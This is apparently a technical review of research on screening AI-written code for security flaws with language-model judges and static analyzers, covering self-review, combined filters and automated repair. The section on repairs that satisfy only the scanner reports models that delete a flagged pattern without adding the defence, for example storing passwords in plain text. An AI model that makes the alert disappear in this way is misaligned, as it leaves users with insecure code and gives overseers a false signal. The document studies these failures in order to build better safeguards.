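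These scores are poor, since a judge that called every program vulnerable would have been right 76% of the time. Most of the errors were missed vulnerabilities, although Gong and colleagues mainly blame false alarms. By their counts, GPT-3.5 gave 273 wrong verdicts, and at most 21 were false alarms, so it missed at least 252 of the 369 vulnerable programs. GPT-4 missed at least 108 of them.

*Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, December 2024) reported no such pattern for vulnerabilities. The researchers had four open-weight models write and judge 356 short C programs. They labeled the flaws using the static analyzer Infer and removed its false alarms by hand. The judges weren't told which model had written each program. In total, the models found 11 of 25 flaws in their own code (44%) and 32 of 75 in the others'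 code (43%).

This near-tie is limited evidence about whether models miss flaws in their own code. Gemma 7B answered yes to most questions and Llama 3 8B answered no to almost all of them, and a judge that always gives the same answer will treat its own code the same as any other code. The other two judges had only 17 flaws in their own code. Llama 3 70B found 1 of its 6, and Mixtral found 7 of its 11.

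The models were much better at fixing vulnerabilities when they had Infer's report. The best two removed 39 of 44 alerts, and only one of the alerts left after all four models' repairs was a real flaw.

However, three of the four models did worst at repairing their own code when the problem was a failed test rather than a vulnerability. Llama 3 8B fixed 11 of its own 37 incorrect programs (30%) and 52 of the other models' 118 (44%). Task difficulty is a simpler explanation than a blind spot, because a model's own incorrect programs all come from tasks it has already failed, while the other models' failures include tasks it can solve. Roytburg and colleagues had to separate bias from difficulty in the same way when they measured self-preference. Difficulty could also explain the small repair gaps that Gong and colleagues found.

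### The 92% recall in CoV-Eval

*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for self-review. On its benchmark, CoV-Eval, 20 models each completed 324 programs and then checked their own code for vulnerabilities. Two small open-weight models, InternLM2-7B and Llama 3 8B, had the highest recall, at 92%.

That figure is almost certainly the share of *secure* programs that the models passed. Llama 3 8B wrote 85 vulnerable programs and 239 secure ones. No whole number of programs out of 85 gives the published 92.05%, but 220 out of 239 does. Its published accuracy implies 238 correct verdicts in total, so it flagged only 18 of the 85 vulnerable programs. The same calculation works for the other models in the table.

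| Model | Published recall | Own vulnerable programs flagged (calculated) | Own secure programs flagged (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2-7B | 92% | 25 of 89 (28%) | 18 of 235 (8%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 18 of 85 (21%) | 19 of 239 (8%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77% | 51 of 84 (61%) | 55 of 240 (23%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 73% | 66 of 81 (81%) | 65 of 243 (27%) |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 68 of 88 (77%) | 87 of 236 (37%) |

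The models with the highest published recall therefore missed most of their own flaws. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo caught about four in five of their own but raised many false alarms.

CoV-Eval also includes a test on 531 of the Copilot programs from the 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues. GPT-4o flagged 475 of the 477 vulnerable programs, compared with 77% of the vulnerable programs it had written itself. The published scores imply that it also flagged 52 of the 54 secure Copilot programs, or 96%, compared with 37% of its own secure programs. GPT-4o flagged nearly everything in the Copilot test, perhaps because of the prompt or the type of program, so its higher recall there doesn't show that it recognised Copilot's flaws more easily than its own.

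The labels for the models' own programs are also unreliable. They came from another model, VC-Judge, which agreed with human experts on 74% to 78% of programs. Mou and colleagues built VC-Judge by training Llama 3 8B further, so if it tends to miss the same flaws as that model, it would have wrongly labeled as secure some of the programs whose flaws Llama 3 8B missed.

### Recognising flaws after writing them

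In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux gave 89 flawed programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. These were nearly all of the programs with solver-confirmed flaws from the paper's test of static analyzers. The models identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable (79%). Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its programs, Llama 3.3 70B 14 of 17, Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 of 18, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 of 19 and GPT-4o 12 of 18.

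Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have knowledge of these flaws but don't apply it when they write code. The result is consistent with this, but every program in the experiment was flawed, so a model that flagged 79% of all code, secure or not, would have produced the same result. This is a realistic concern because judges often flag fixed code. Some of the 70 reviews may also have reported a different problem from the one the solver confirmed, in which case the models missed more than 21% of the confirmed flaws.

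The experiment can't show whether models are worse at finding flaws in their own code either, because no model reviewed another model's code. GPT-4o's 67% could mean that it overlooks its own mistakes, that it is a weaker reviewer than Mistral Large, or that the flaws in its code were harder to find. The ranking is also uncertain because there were so few programs. The 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 84% for GPT-4o and 82% to 100% for Mistral Large.

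Rahman and colleagues ran a larger and more recent comparison using SPLASH, the method that scores how reluctant a model is to copy code during a security review. Each of 11 open-weight models used it to choose the most secure of its own programs for each task, and the results were compared with those of a single auditor, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Given six programs per task, the models chose a secure one 67.5% of the time and the auditor 74.3%.

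Much of this gap probably reflects differences in ability. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose a secure program in 50% of its own sets, compared with 84% for the auditor. The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder did so in 74%, compared with 77% for the auditor.

The auditor was also one of the 11 authors, so its results on its own code can be compared with its results on other code:

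| Programs written by | Sets of programs | Auditor chose a secure program | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor itself | 87 | 72% | 56% |
| The other ten models | 1,218 | 74.5% | 52.6% |

The auditor beat random choice by 16 points on its own code and by 22 points on the others'. A blind spot would produce a gap in this direction, but with only 87 sets, the margin of error on the 72% is about nine points. Some smaller models also located flaws in their own code better than the auditor did, which would be unlikely if they had a strong blind spot. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, ranked the vulnerable statement first in 60% of its insecure programs, while the auditor did so in 45% of the same programs.

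### Adding a second reviewer

Two studies from 2026, each by a single author, tested whether a second model finds defects that the first one misses. Neither was limited to security.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 Korean-language items (ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and fresh sessions of Claude then reviewed the items. The table shows how many errors different pairs of reviews found. The last two rows leave out one item because a GPT-5.4 session failed.

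| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
| --- | --- |
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same items | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

Replacing the second of two Claude reviews with one by GPT-5.4 significantly improved the results (adjusted p = 0.006). But the mixed pair's advantage over two GPT-5.4 reviews was not significant (adjusted p = 0.184). Much of the gain could therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material rather than a different one.

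The results also varied between runs. Claude's three reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the mixed pair in the table includes the review that found 56. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, while Claude pairs found 30% to 43%.

Claude and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the same errors, or 43% of the total. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 36%. The joint miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.31, which is between the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from the same family and for models from different families.

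On the ten pieces of code, the same-model reviewer had the highest F1, 41% against 37% for the better of the two GPT-5.4 setups. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored much higher, 42% against 25%. Claude's overall F1 was similar in a new session (28.6%) and in the session where it had written the material (27.1%), although in the new session Claude also couldn't see the original request.

Claude planted the errors deliberately, which is the main limitation for this question. A model wouldn't necessarily make the same mistakes by accident, so Song's experiment is better evidence of how well two reviewers complement each other than of blind spots. A program determined which errors each review had found, partly by matching Korean keywords. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

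In *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, Stone (2026) studied defects that arose naturally in one organisation's software. Two to four models reviewed each of 18 items, mostly code changes, and a person confirmed 154 issues. For 87 of those issues (56.5%), only one of the reviewing models caught the problem.

Stone recommends using models from different providers. But no model reviewed the same code twice under the same conditions, so a second review by the same model might have found some of the issues that another provider's model found. The coverage figures also exaggerate the benefit. One provider's models found 33.6% of the issues on average, and two providers' models found 57.1%, but an issue is counted as missed even if the provider's models never saw the code. Moonshot's Kimi model, for example, found 47 of the 100 issues in the code it reviewed, but its coverage is calculated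 as 47 of 154.

The list of confirmed issues consists almost entirely of ones that at least one model reported. If every model missed a flaw, the flaw isn't in the data, so the study can't measure the shared blind spots that matter most for a filter. A Claude model also helped draft the answer key, although Claude models were among the reviewers.

In some reviews, Claude Opus read code that another Opus session had written. It missed defects that other companies' models caught, but it alone caught six confirmed issues, including some of the most consequential. Stone concludes that the direction of any bias is unknown.

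### Three explanations for a missed flaw

When a model writes a flaw and later approves it, the remedy depends on the cause. The model may not have learned the relevant rule, it may have learned the rule but failed to apply it, or the code may not show that the rule applies.

**Missing knowledge** is the clearest reason a model might miss flaws in its own code. Zietsman (2026) planted one error in each of five functions that depended on specialist rules, then had four reviewers each check every function five times. One function calculated the fuel an aircraft must keep in reserve, which is 30 minutes' worth for jets and 45 for piston aircraft, but the code swapped the two numbers. Gemini caught the error in all five runs, while Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q, which also uses a Claude model, never did. Claude stated that the swapped values were the official rule. A model that gets the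 rule wrong could write the same error and then approve it, while a reviewer with the right knowledge would catch it.

A judge should have less trouble catching flaws caused by **knowledge not used while writing**. Rahman and colleagues give the example of storing a password's hash without a salt, a random value that gives identical passwords different hashes. Capable models write this flaw but can identify it when asked to review the code. In another of Zietsman's experiments, Claude reviewed Claude-written functions with five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and caught all five in every run.

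Reminding models about security before they write code usually has only a small effect, although it should help if they already have the knowledge. When Blain and Noiseux told five models to follow security best practices, the average share of flawed programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Mistral Large still wrote flaws in 54% of its programs, although it recognised all 17 of the flawed programs it reviewed. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that asking models to list likely vulnerabilities before coding reduced insecure output by 1.9% on average and by 12.4% for GPT-4o, as measured by CodeQL. Warnings that named the right weakness and explained how to avoid it worked better.

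The effect may be small because a flaw is easier to notice in finished code than to anticipate. Another possible reason is that self-review scores exaggerate what models know, because a judge that flags everything scores well in experiments that include no secure code. Self-review can also fail, and Han and colleagues describe a model that missed an omission when it reviewed its own draft.

**Intent that the code doesn't show** is a problem for every reviewer. Another of Zietsman's functions checked the order of medical diagnosis codes. Under the official guidelines, a code for an external cause, such as a fall, can't be the main diagnosis, but the function allowed it. All four reviewers missed the error in all five runs.

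Zietsman concludes that the rule was missing from every model's training data. That may be right, but a model could also know the rule and not realise that this function was supposed to enforce it. Asking each model to state the rule would help distinguish these explanations. In an earlier version of a related test, the descriptions inside the functions stated the rules, and Zietsman found that the reviewer was only comparing the code with its description, so he removed the rules and repeated the test.

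Rahman and colleagues found a similar problem with security flaws. Some of their tests enforced a requirement that was not in the prompt, and every judge that worked from the code did poorly on those tasks. The invoice page without an ownership check is another example.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if a judge reviews the flawed code.

| Reason for the flaw | Same model reviews the code | Different model reviews the code | Prompt states the requirement |
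| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing knowledge | Usually misses it | Catches it if it knows the rule | Usually catches it |
| Knowledge not used while writing | Often catches it | Often catches it | Usually catches it |
| Intent not visible in the code | Misses it or guesses | Misses it or guesses | Usually catches it |

There is a strong reason to choose a judge from another model family only when the model that wrote the code misses a flaw because it lacks the relevant knowledge. If it misses a flaw because the intent was never stated, a written list of who may access what would probably help more than another model.

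### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would have each model in a group write code and then judge all the code, without being told which model wrote it. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study correctness, with eight models judging one another's functions and human-written ones. Even the best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half the incorrect functions. A security version would also need both vulnerable and secure code from each author.

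With two models, A and B, let m_AB be the share of B's flaws that A misses, and define the other miss rates in the same way. Then:

own-code effect = ½[(m_AA − m_BA) − (m_AB − m_BB)]

The first difference is how much worse A is than B at finding flaws in A's code. The second is how much worse A is than B at finding flaws in B's code. Subtracting the second from the first removes the effects of one judge being stricter overall and of one author's flaws being harder to find. A positive result means the models miss flaws in their own code more often than those two factors predict.

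In Dolcetti and colleagues' results, Llama 3 70B missed 5 of the 6 flaws in its own code and 8 of the 11 in Mixtral's, while Mixtral missed 4 of its own 11 and 1 of Llama's 6. On average, the two models' miss rates were 15 percentage points higher on their own code than on each other's, even though the totals for all four models showed almost no difference between their own code and other code. But with only 17 flaws, the 95% interval runs from roughly −13 to +44 points, so the data are compatible with a large blind spot or none.

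Researchers should make the same calculation for false-positive rates. If a model flags its own code less often than other code, whether or not the code is vulnerable, the likely cause is self-preference.

The secure programs should match the vulnerable ones closely, but models rarely produce such pairs. Rahman and colleagues generated several programs per task with the same model and settings, and for 86% of the insecure working programs, all the other working programs in the set were insecure too. Researchers would therefore have to correct each flaw with as small a change as possible. A person or a model outside the experiment should make the change, so that it doesn't favour one of the judges.

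Security tests would be the best source of labels, but they need checking too. Crupi and colleagues excluded 26 Java problems because an empty or dummy function could pass the tests.

The experiment would have to be much larger than existing ones. If judges miss about 30% of flaws, detecting a 10-point difference between their miss rates on their own code and on the other model's code with 80% power would take roughly 165 vulnerable programs from each of two models. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 660 from each. Somewhat fewer would be enough if the two judges tend to miss the same flaws.

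Collecting that many flaws from current models would be slow. On 80 tasks, Rahman and colleagues found that 6% of Claude Opus 5's working programs and 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were insecure. At those rates, 165 flaws would require about 2,000 to 2,800 working programs from each model. The programs would also have to come from many tasks, because repeating a task often produces the same flaw.

To help explain any misses, researchers could also have each judge review the code again with the security requirement in the prompt, and separately ask it about the relevant rule. If a judge couldn't state the rule, missing knowledge would be the likely cause. If it could state the rule but caught the flaw only when given the requirement, the original code probably didn't make the intent clear enough.

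## Running both filters together

A team that runs an analyzer and a judge has to decide what happens when they disagree. It can block code if either filter flags it, block only if both do, or have the judge discard the analyzer's false alerts. Depending on this choice, the pair can catch more flaws than the better filter alone or fewer than the worse one alone.

### Blocking on either flag or on both

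Let r₁ and r₂ be the recall of the two filters, and r₁₂ the share of vulnerable programs that both flag. Then:

recall if either flag blocks = r₁ + r₂ − r₁₂

recall if only both flags block = r₁₂

The false-positive rates combine in the same way. Blocking code that either filter flags therefore catches at least as many flaws as using one filter alone, but it also raises at least as many false alarms. Blocking only code that both filters flag catches no more flaws than one filter alone and raises no more false alarms.

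Firouzi and Ghafari report how often their two analyzers agreed, so their GPT-4o programs are the example here. Of the 421 vulnerable programs, CodeQL flagged about 143, Semgrep flagged about 227, and both flagged about 126. At least one analyzer therefore flagged about 244 (143 + 227 − 126). The last column assumes that only 5% of the code is vulnerable.

| Rule | Vulnerable programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | Recall | Precision | Precision at 5% prevalence |
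| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both must flag | 126 of 421 | 40 of 659 | 30% | 76% | 21% |
| Either may flag | 244 of 421 | 241 of 659 | 58% | 50% | 8% |

Requiring both tools to flag a case raised precision because Semgrep also flagged 88% of the cases CodeQL flagged correctly, but only 56% of those it flagged falsely. If a second filter flagged both groups at the same rate, requiring its flag as well would lower recall and leave precision unchanged.

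Adding CodeQL to Semgrep helped very little. Together they caught roughly 17 more vulnerable programs than Semgrep alone, but raised about 31 more false alarms. The two analyzers mostly miss the same flaws, so both missed 42%, compared with the 30% expected if their misses had been independent.

A judge might complement an analyzer better, but its false alarms matter too. Suppose a team pairs CodeQL with a judge like Claude Opus 5.5, which flagged 94% of vulnerable functions and 54% of fixed ones in the SBVUL test. The two tools were scored on different code, so the combined figures are only illustrative. Blocking code that either tool flags would catch at least 94% of flaws but also stop at least 54% of secure code. Blocking only code that both tools flag would catch at most 34% of flaws and stop at most 11% of secure code.

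### Letting a judge sort the alerts

In the third arrangement, the analyzer runs first. Each alert goes to the judge with the code around it, and the judge decides whether the problem is real. Developers see only the alerts that the judge keeps.

Running both filters together is popular because analyzers raise many false alarms. According to research cited in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026), developers expect a false-positive rate (here probably the share of alerts that are false) below 15–20% before they adopt an analyzer. More than 76% of warnings can be irrelevant to real vulnerabilities.

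Using the judge to sort the analyzer's alerts can raise precision but not recall. If the analyzer has recall r and the judge keeps a share t of the true alerts, the combined recall is r × t, which is at most r. The judge never sees code that the analyzer didn't flag, so it can't find a missing permission check there.

The gain in precision can still be large. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, methods combining a language model with static analysis removed 94–98% of false alarms and kept a high share of real bugs. Across the methods tested, sorting one alert took 2.1 to 109.5 seconds and cost $0.0011 to $0.12.

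If 50 of 1,000 functions (5%) were flawed, CodeQL would raise 17 true alerts and 102 false ones. If a judge then removed 94% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the true ones (an assumed figure), developers would see 15 true alerts and 6 false ones. Precision would rise from 14% to 71%, but the two filters together would miss 35 of the 50 flaws, two more than CodeQL alone.

The number of true alerts a judge discards therefore matters as much as the number of false ones it removes. In one experiment in *Trusting the Tool*, the model deepseek-chat checked warnings from a purpose-built analyzer against C and C++ code. It rejected 79% of the false warnings but also 45% of the accurate ones. An accurate warning in this test meant only that a function didn't guarantee something, which isn't necessarily a vulnerability. But if a judge rejected real alerts at that rate, CodeQL's recall would fall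 from 34% to 19%.

Some published results report only the reduction in false positives. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026), for example, cites a system called SAST-Genius that reduced them by 91%. That figure alone can't show whether the system was worth using, because a judge that rejected every alert would remove all the false positives along with every real vulnerability the analyzer had found.

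Another way to remove recurring false alarms is to correct the rule that causes them. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* changes CodeQL's queries so that these alerts never appear. This keeps the results repeatable and avoids paying for a model to reject the same false alarm every day, but somebody has to find the pattern behind the false alarms first.

### A judge that also looks for other flaws

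Recall can rise if the judge reads the analyzer's report and then reviews all the code itself. Yarema, Zagorodna and colleagues tried this on ten C# snippets, with DeepSeek V3 as the judge and Roslyn as the analyzer (*Research on a hybrid approach to detecting software code vulnerabilities*, 2026). The totals below come from their results for each snippet.

| Filter | Known flaws found | False alarms |
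| --- | --- | --- |
| Roslyn | 27 of 32 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27 of 32 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 with Roslyn's report | 30 of 32 | 2 |

The gain in recall is only three flaws, and a team could have had about the same gain by accepting the findings of both filters, without showing the model the report. In eight of the ten snippets, at least one filter had found every flaw by itself, so the combined findings would have included at least 29 of the 32 flaws. The advantage of the combined review was that it raised only two false alarms. However, in one snippet the model with the report found only two of the three flaws that Roslyn had found alone.

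*Integration of Large Language Models (LLMs) and Static Analysis* (Santas Ciavatta, Bermejo Higuera and colleagues, 2026) used 2,740 small Java programs from the OWASP Benchmark, a standard test for analyzers. It combined the analyzer FindSecBugs with Google's Gemini and with several models that run on a laptop. FindSecBugs alone did best when the goal was to find as many flaws as possible, as for business-critical software. FindSecBugs and Gemini together did best in the three scenarios that gave more weight to avoiding false alarms. The models are old (the newest Gemini was 2.0 Flash), so a current model might add more recall.

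A report can also mislead the judge. *Trusting the Tool* tested 11 model configurations on 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, comparing the effects of true and false notes about the same operations. False assurances that a missing check was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings about fixed code never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false warnings but only 28% of false assurances.

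The assurances in that study made specific claims, such as that a check existed on a certain line. A report with no alerts is vaguer, but a judge could easily take it as an assurance too. Having the judge review the code before it sees the report avoids this risk.

If the judge does need the analyzer's claims, checking them first helps. When a separate call compared each claim with the code and listed the contradicted ones, deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, improved by 6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Instructions in the judge's own prompt were less reliable. The best instruction raised accuracy by 18 points in the first experiment but by only 8 points on new functions, which wasn't statistically significant.

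### Returning an alert to the assistant

When a filter flags code, many systems send the alert back to the assistant, which rewrites the code. The rewritten code then has to be secure and still work.

In November 2026, Lunghi and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. Their own method, *Steering*, deletes the code from the flagged line onwards and adds the alert to the prompt. *Comment* puts the analyzer's message into the code as a comment instead. They also tested FDSP, an earlier method that repairs the finished program until the analyzer raises no alerts, and Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes its own code without an analyzer.

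The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because analyzers tend to flag their solutions. A language-model judge decided whether each program worked and whether it was secure. The last column gives the number of tokens the model wrote relative to the number it wrote without guidance.

| Method | Works | Secure | Works and is secure | Works and has no alerts | Tokens |
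| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7× |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3× |

Steering raised the share of secure programs by 23 percentage points but lowered the share of working programs by 14. The share that were both secure and working rose by 12 points. Self-Refine did almost as well without an analyzer, so much of the gain may come from having the model recheck its code. However, Steering used less than a tenth as many tokens as Self-Refine.

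These were the best conditions for an analyzer. On SecEvalPlus, the analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, and none of the methods improved results significantly. On BaxBench, Steering lowered the share of DeepSeek's applications that both worked and were secure from 38.9% to 28.6%, largely because it removed the network setting that the tasks required. Two older Qwen2.5 models did not benefit significantly on any of the three benchmarks.

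Whether a repair worked depended on the model and the kind of change. One Semgrep rule flags `eval`, and replacing `eval` often means restructuring the program. Steering solved 21 of 33 such cases with DeepSeek and broke none, but with Qwen2.5-72B it solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. Swapping an unsafe XML parser for a safe one is much simpler, and there Qwen2.5-72B solved 9 of 99 cases and broke 6.

Developers often ignore false alarms, which leaves the code intact, but models tend to change the code in response. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before they reach the model, and suggest letting the model either fix a finding or justify the flagged behaviour from the specification. A judge could filter out the conflicting alerts, as long as it also receives the specification.

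### Warning the model while it reasons

A model that reasons before answering often drafts the program in its reasoning. Han and colleagues found that between 52% and nearly 100% of the lines in the final code had already appeared in a draft, depending on the model and benchmark. Their system, SecReason, scans these drafts and warns the model before it delivers an answer.

SecReason parses the draft as the model writes it. After each complete statement, it applies the rules that need only one statement, such as a rule against a weak hash function. Rules that trace data through several statements run later, at the end of a relevant function or class, at the end of a block of code, and when the model has finished.

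If a rule matches, SecReason pauses the model and adds a short warning to its reasoning. The warning names the weakness, quotes the code and suggests a fix that keeps the program working. The model then continues from the same point. Each rule can interrupt at most three times. Scanning took 0.9% of generation time on average and never more than 3.2%.

Han and colleagues tested the system with two models on tasks where the model had written insecure code at least once in five attempts. The table gives the share of programs that passed both the functional and the security tests, which don't depend on the scanner.

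| Model and benchmark | No help | Security instructions in the prompt | Repair after the answer | SecReason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6, CWEval | 14.4% | 66.2% | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.6, SecCodeBench | 10.8% | 57.4% | 67.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemma 4, CWEval | 4.5% | 63.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Gemma 4, SecCodeBench | 8.6% | 55.5% | 77.3% | 81.4% |

The improvement over ordinary repair is only two to six points, but ordinary repair used 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens. SecReason also raised the share of SecCodeBench programs that didn't work from 9.2% to 24.1% for Qwen and from 2.3% to 17.7% for Gemma, mainly because the models' repairs called functions that the installed libraries didn't have.

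These results depend on unusually good rules. A language model wrote the rules after seeing insecure answers to the same tasks, and they caught 99.7% of the insecure programs. When Han and colleagues wrote rules from half of the tasks, those rules caught 97% of the insecure programs on that half and only 7% on the other half.

With Semgrep's official rules, the share of working, secure programs rose from 12.6% to 27.7% for Qwen and from 6.9% to 23.2% for Gemma. Those rules caught only 37% of insecure programs. A team that installed SecReason without writing its own rules would probably get results closer to these than to those in the table.

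False alarms seem to do less harm when they arrive during the model's reasoning than after its answer. On 15 tasks with secure solutions, Han and colleagues deliberately used rules that flagged harmless code. With repair after the answer, the share of Qwen's programs that failed rose from 5.3% to as much as 14.7%. With SecReason, which warns during reasoning, it rose from 2.7% to at most 6.7%. In the runs they read, the model explicitly rejected 45% of the false warnings that arrived during reasoning and accepted 75% of those that arrived after the answer.

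Leaving the suggested fix out of the warning lowered success by 20 points for Qwen and 26 for Gemma. A system like this needs to read the model's full reasoning and interrupt it, so users of closed models can't add it themselves.

### Repairs that satisfy only the scanner

An alert disappears when the code stops matching a rule, even if the flaw remains. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, gave open-weight models 21 short insecure programs and asked them to fix the vulnerability in each. Of the 131 repairs, 77% removed the insecure pattern and added the right defence. Another 16% removed the pattern without adding the defence. For example, a repair could delete the weak MD5 hash and store the passwords as plain text.

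A scanner that looked only for insecure patterns would have passed both groups and reported a 93% success rate. Rashidi used simple text patterns to recognise the defences too, so some of the 16% may be valid fixes that the patterns didn't cover, and some of the 77% may use the right function incorrectly.

The models did best when a standard replacement existed. They fixed 27 of 28 SQL injection flaws, but none of three open redirects and only two of seven path traversal flaws in Python. Fixing open redirects and path traversal requires adding a new check, which is also hard to verify with a pattern rule.

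Lunghi and colleagues show how much the choice of score can matter. In their results for DeepSeek on RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of working programs without alerts by 47 points, but the share of working, secure programs by only 12. Comment more than doubled the share of working programs without alerts, while the share of working, secure programs fell from 52.5% to 45.7%. A team that counted only alerts would have adopted Comment, which may have made its code worse.

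The second version of Surikov's August 2026 pipeline has this problem. In both versions, four Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 tasks, and another model reviewed the programs and returned its findings with examples of similar attacks. In the first version, the coding models repaired their programs using only this review. In the second, they also received alerts from CodeQL and Bandit, the same tools that then scored the programs from both versions.

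| Model | Fewer alerts after the model's review | Fewer alerts after the review and the analyzers' alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49% | 69% |
| Opus 4.8 | 9% | 29% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 39% | 56% |
| Sonnet 5 | 54% | 56% |
| All four | 42% | 57% |

The first column is better evidence, because the assistant hadn't seen the alerts that would decide its score. The extra reduction in the second column could reflect safer code or just code that avoids triggering the analyzers' rules. Surikov also chose weaknesses that the analyzers cover, and the reported measures don't include whether the programs still worked. Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced a type of alert that wasn't there before.

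To avoid this, a team can score repairs with a check that wasn't used to prompt them. Functional tests would reveal a deleted feature, and an attack on the running program would reveal a missing defence. A judge that isn't given the alert is a weaker substitute, but it can at least detect that the passwords are now in plain text.

### Choosing a filter for each screening point

While the assistant is suggesting code, a filter has only a fraction of a second to run. Pattern rules are fast enough, and so was the language model in Copilot's 2023 filter. A false alarm at this stage usually means discarding one suggestion, so the filter can be fairly strict about hard-coded passwords and similar patterns. It can't do much about flaws that depend on the rest of the project.

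An agent can wait longer for a result, and GitHub and Anthropic already return findings to their agents as they work. But agents are also likely to act on false alarms, so it makes sense to run an analyzer, have a judge sort the alerts, and return only those with a clear fix. At Tencent, sorting cost at most 12 cents and took at most two minutes per alert, which is practical unless the analyzer is very noisy. The project's functional tests should run again after every repair.

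Before a merge, the whole change is available and a review can take minutes. This is the best place to run the two filters separately, with the judge reading the surrounding project and not the analyzer's report. The team can then treat their flags differently:

| Result before the merge | Reasonable response | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The analyzer matches a rule that has proved precise on the team's code | Block | The result is repeatable, and a developer can check the rule |
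| Both filters report the same flaw | Block | Agreement removes many false alarms |
| Only the judge reports a flaw | Post a comment, and require a person's approval for sensitive code | The finding may be a missing permission check or a false alarm |
| The analyzer matches a noisy rule and the judge rejects the alert | Record the alert and review a sample | The judge may be discarding real flaws |
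| Neither filter reports a flaw | Continue with normal review | Many flaws get past both |

GitHub already makes a similar distinction by letting CodeQL alerts, but not AI Scan findings, block a merge. Anthropic's Code Review costs enough that a team might reserve it for larger or riskier changes. OpenAI's preference for few false alarms suits a reviewer whose comments developers can ignore, but it makes a review without comments weaker evidence that the code is secure.

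None of the experiments on combined filters tested these products as a whole, so a team has to measure its own setup. It can estimate precision from the alerts that developers confirm or reject. Recall is harder to estimate because someone also has to search for flaws in a sample of the code that both filters passed.
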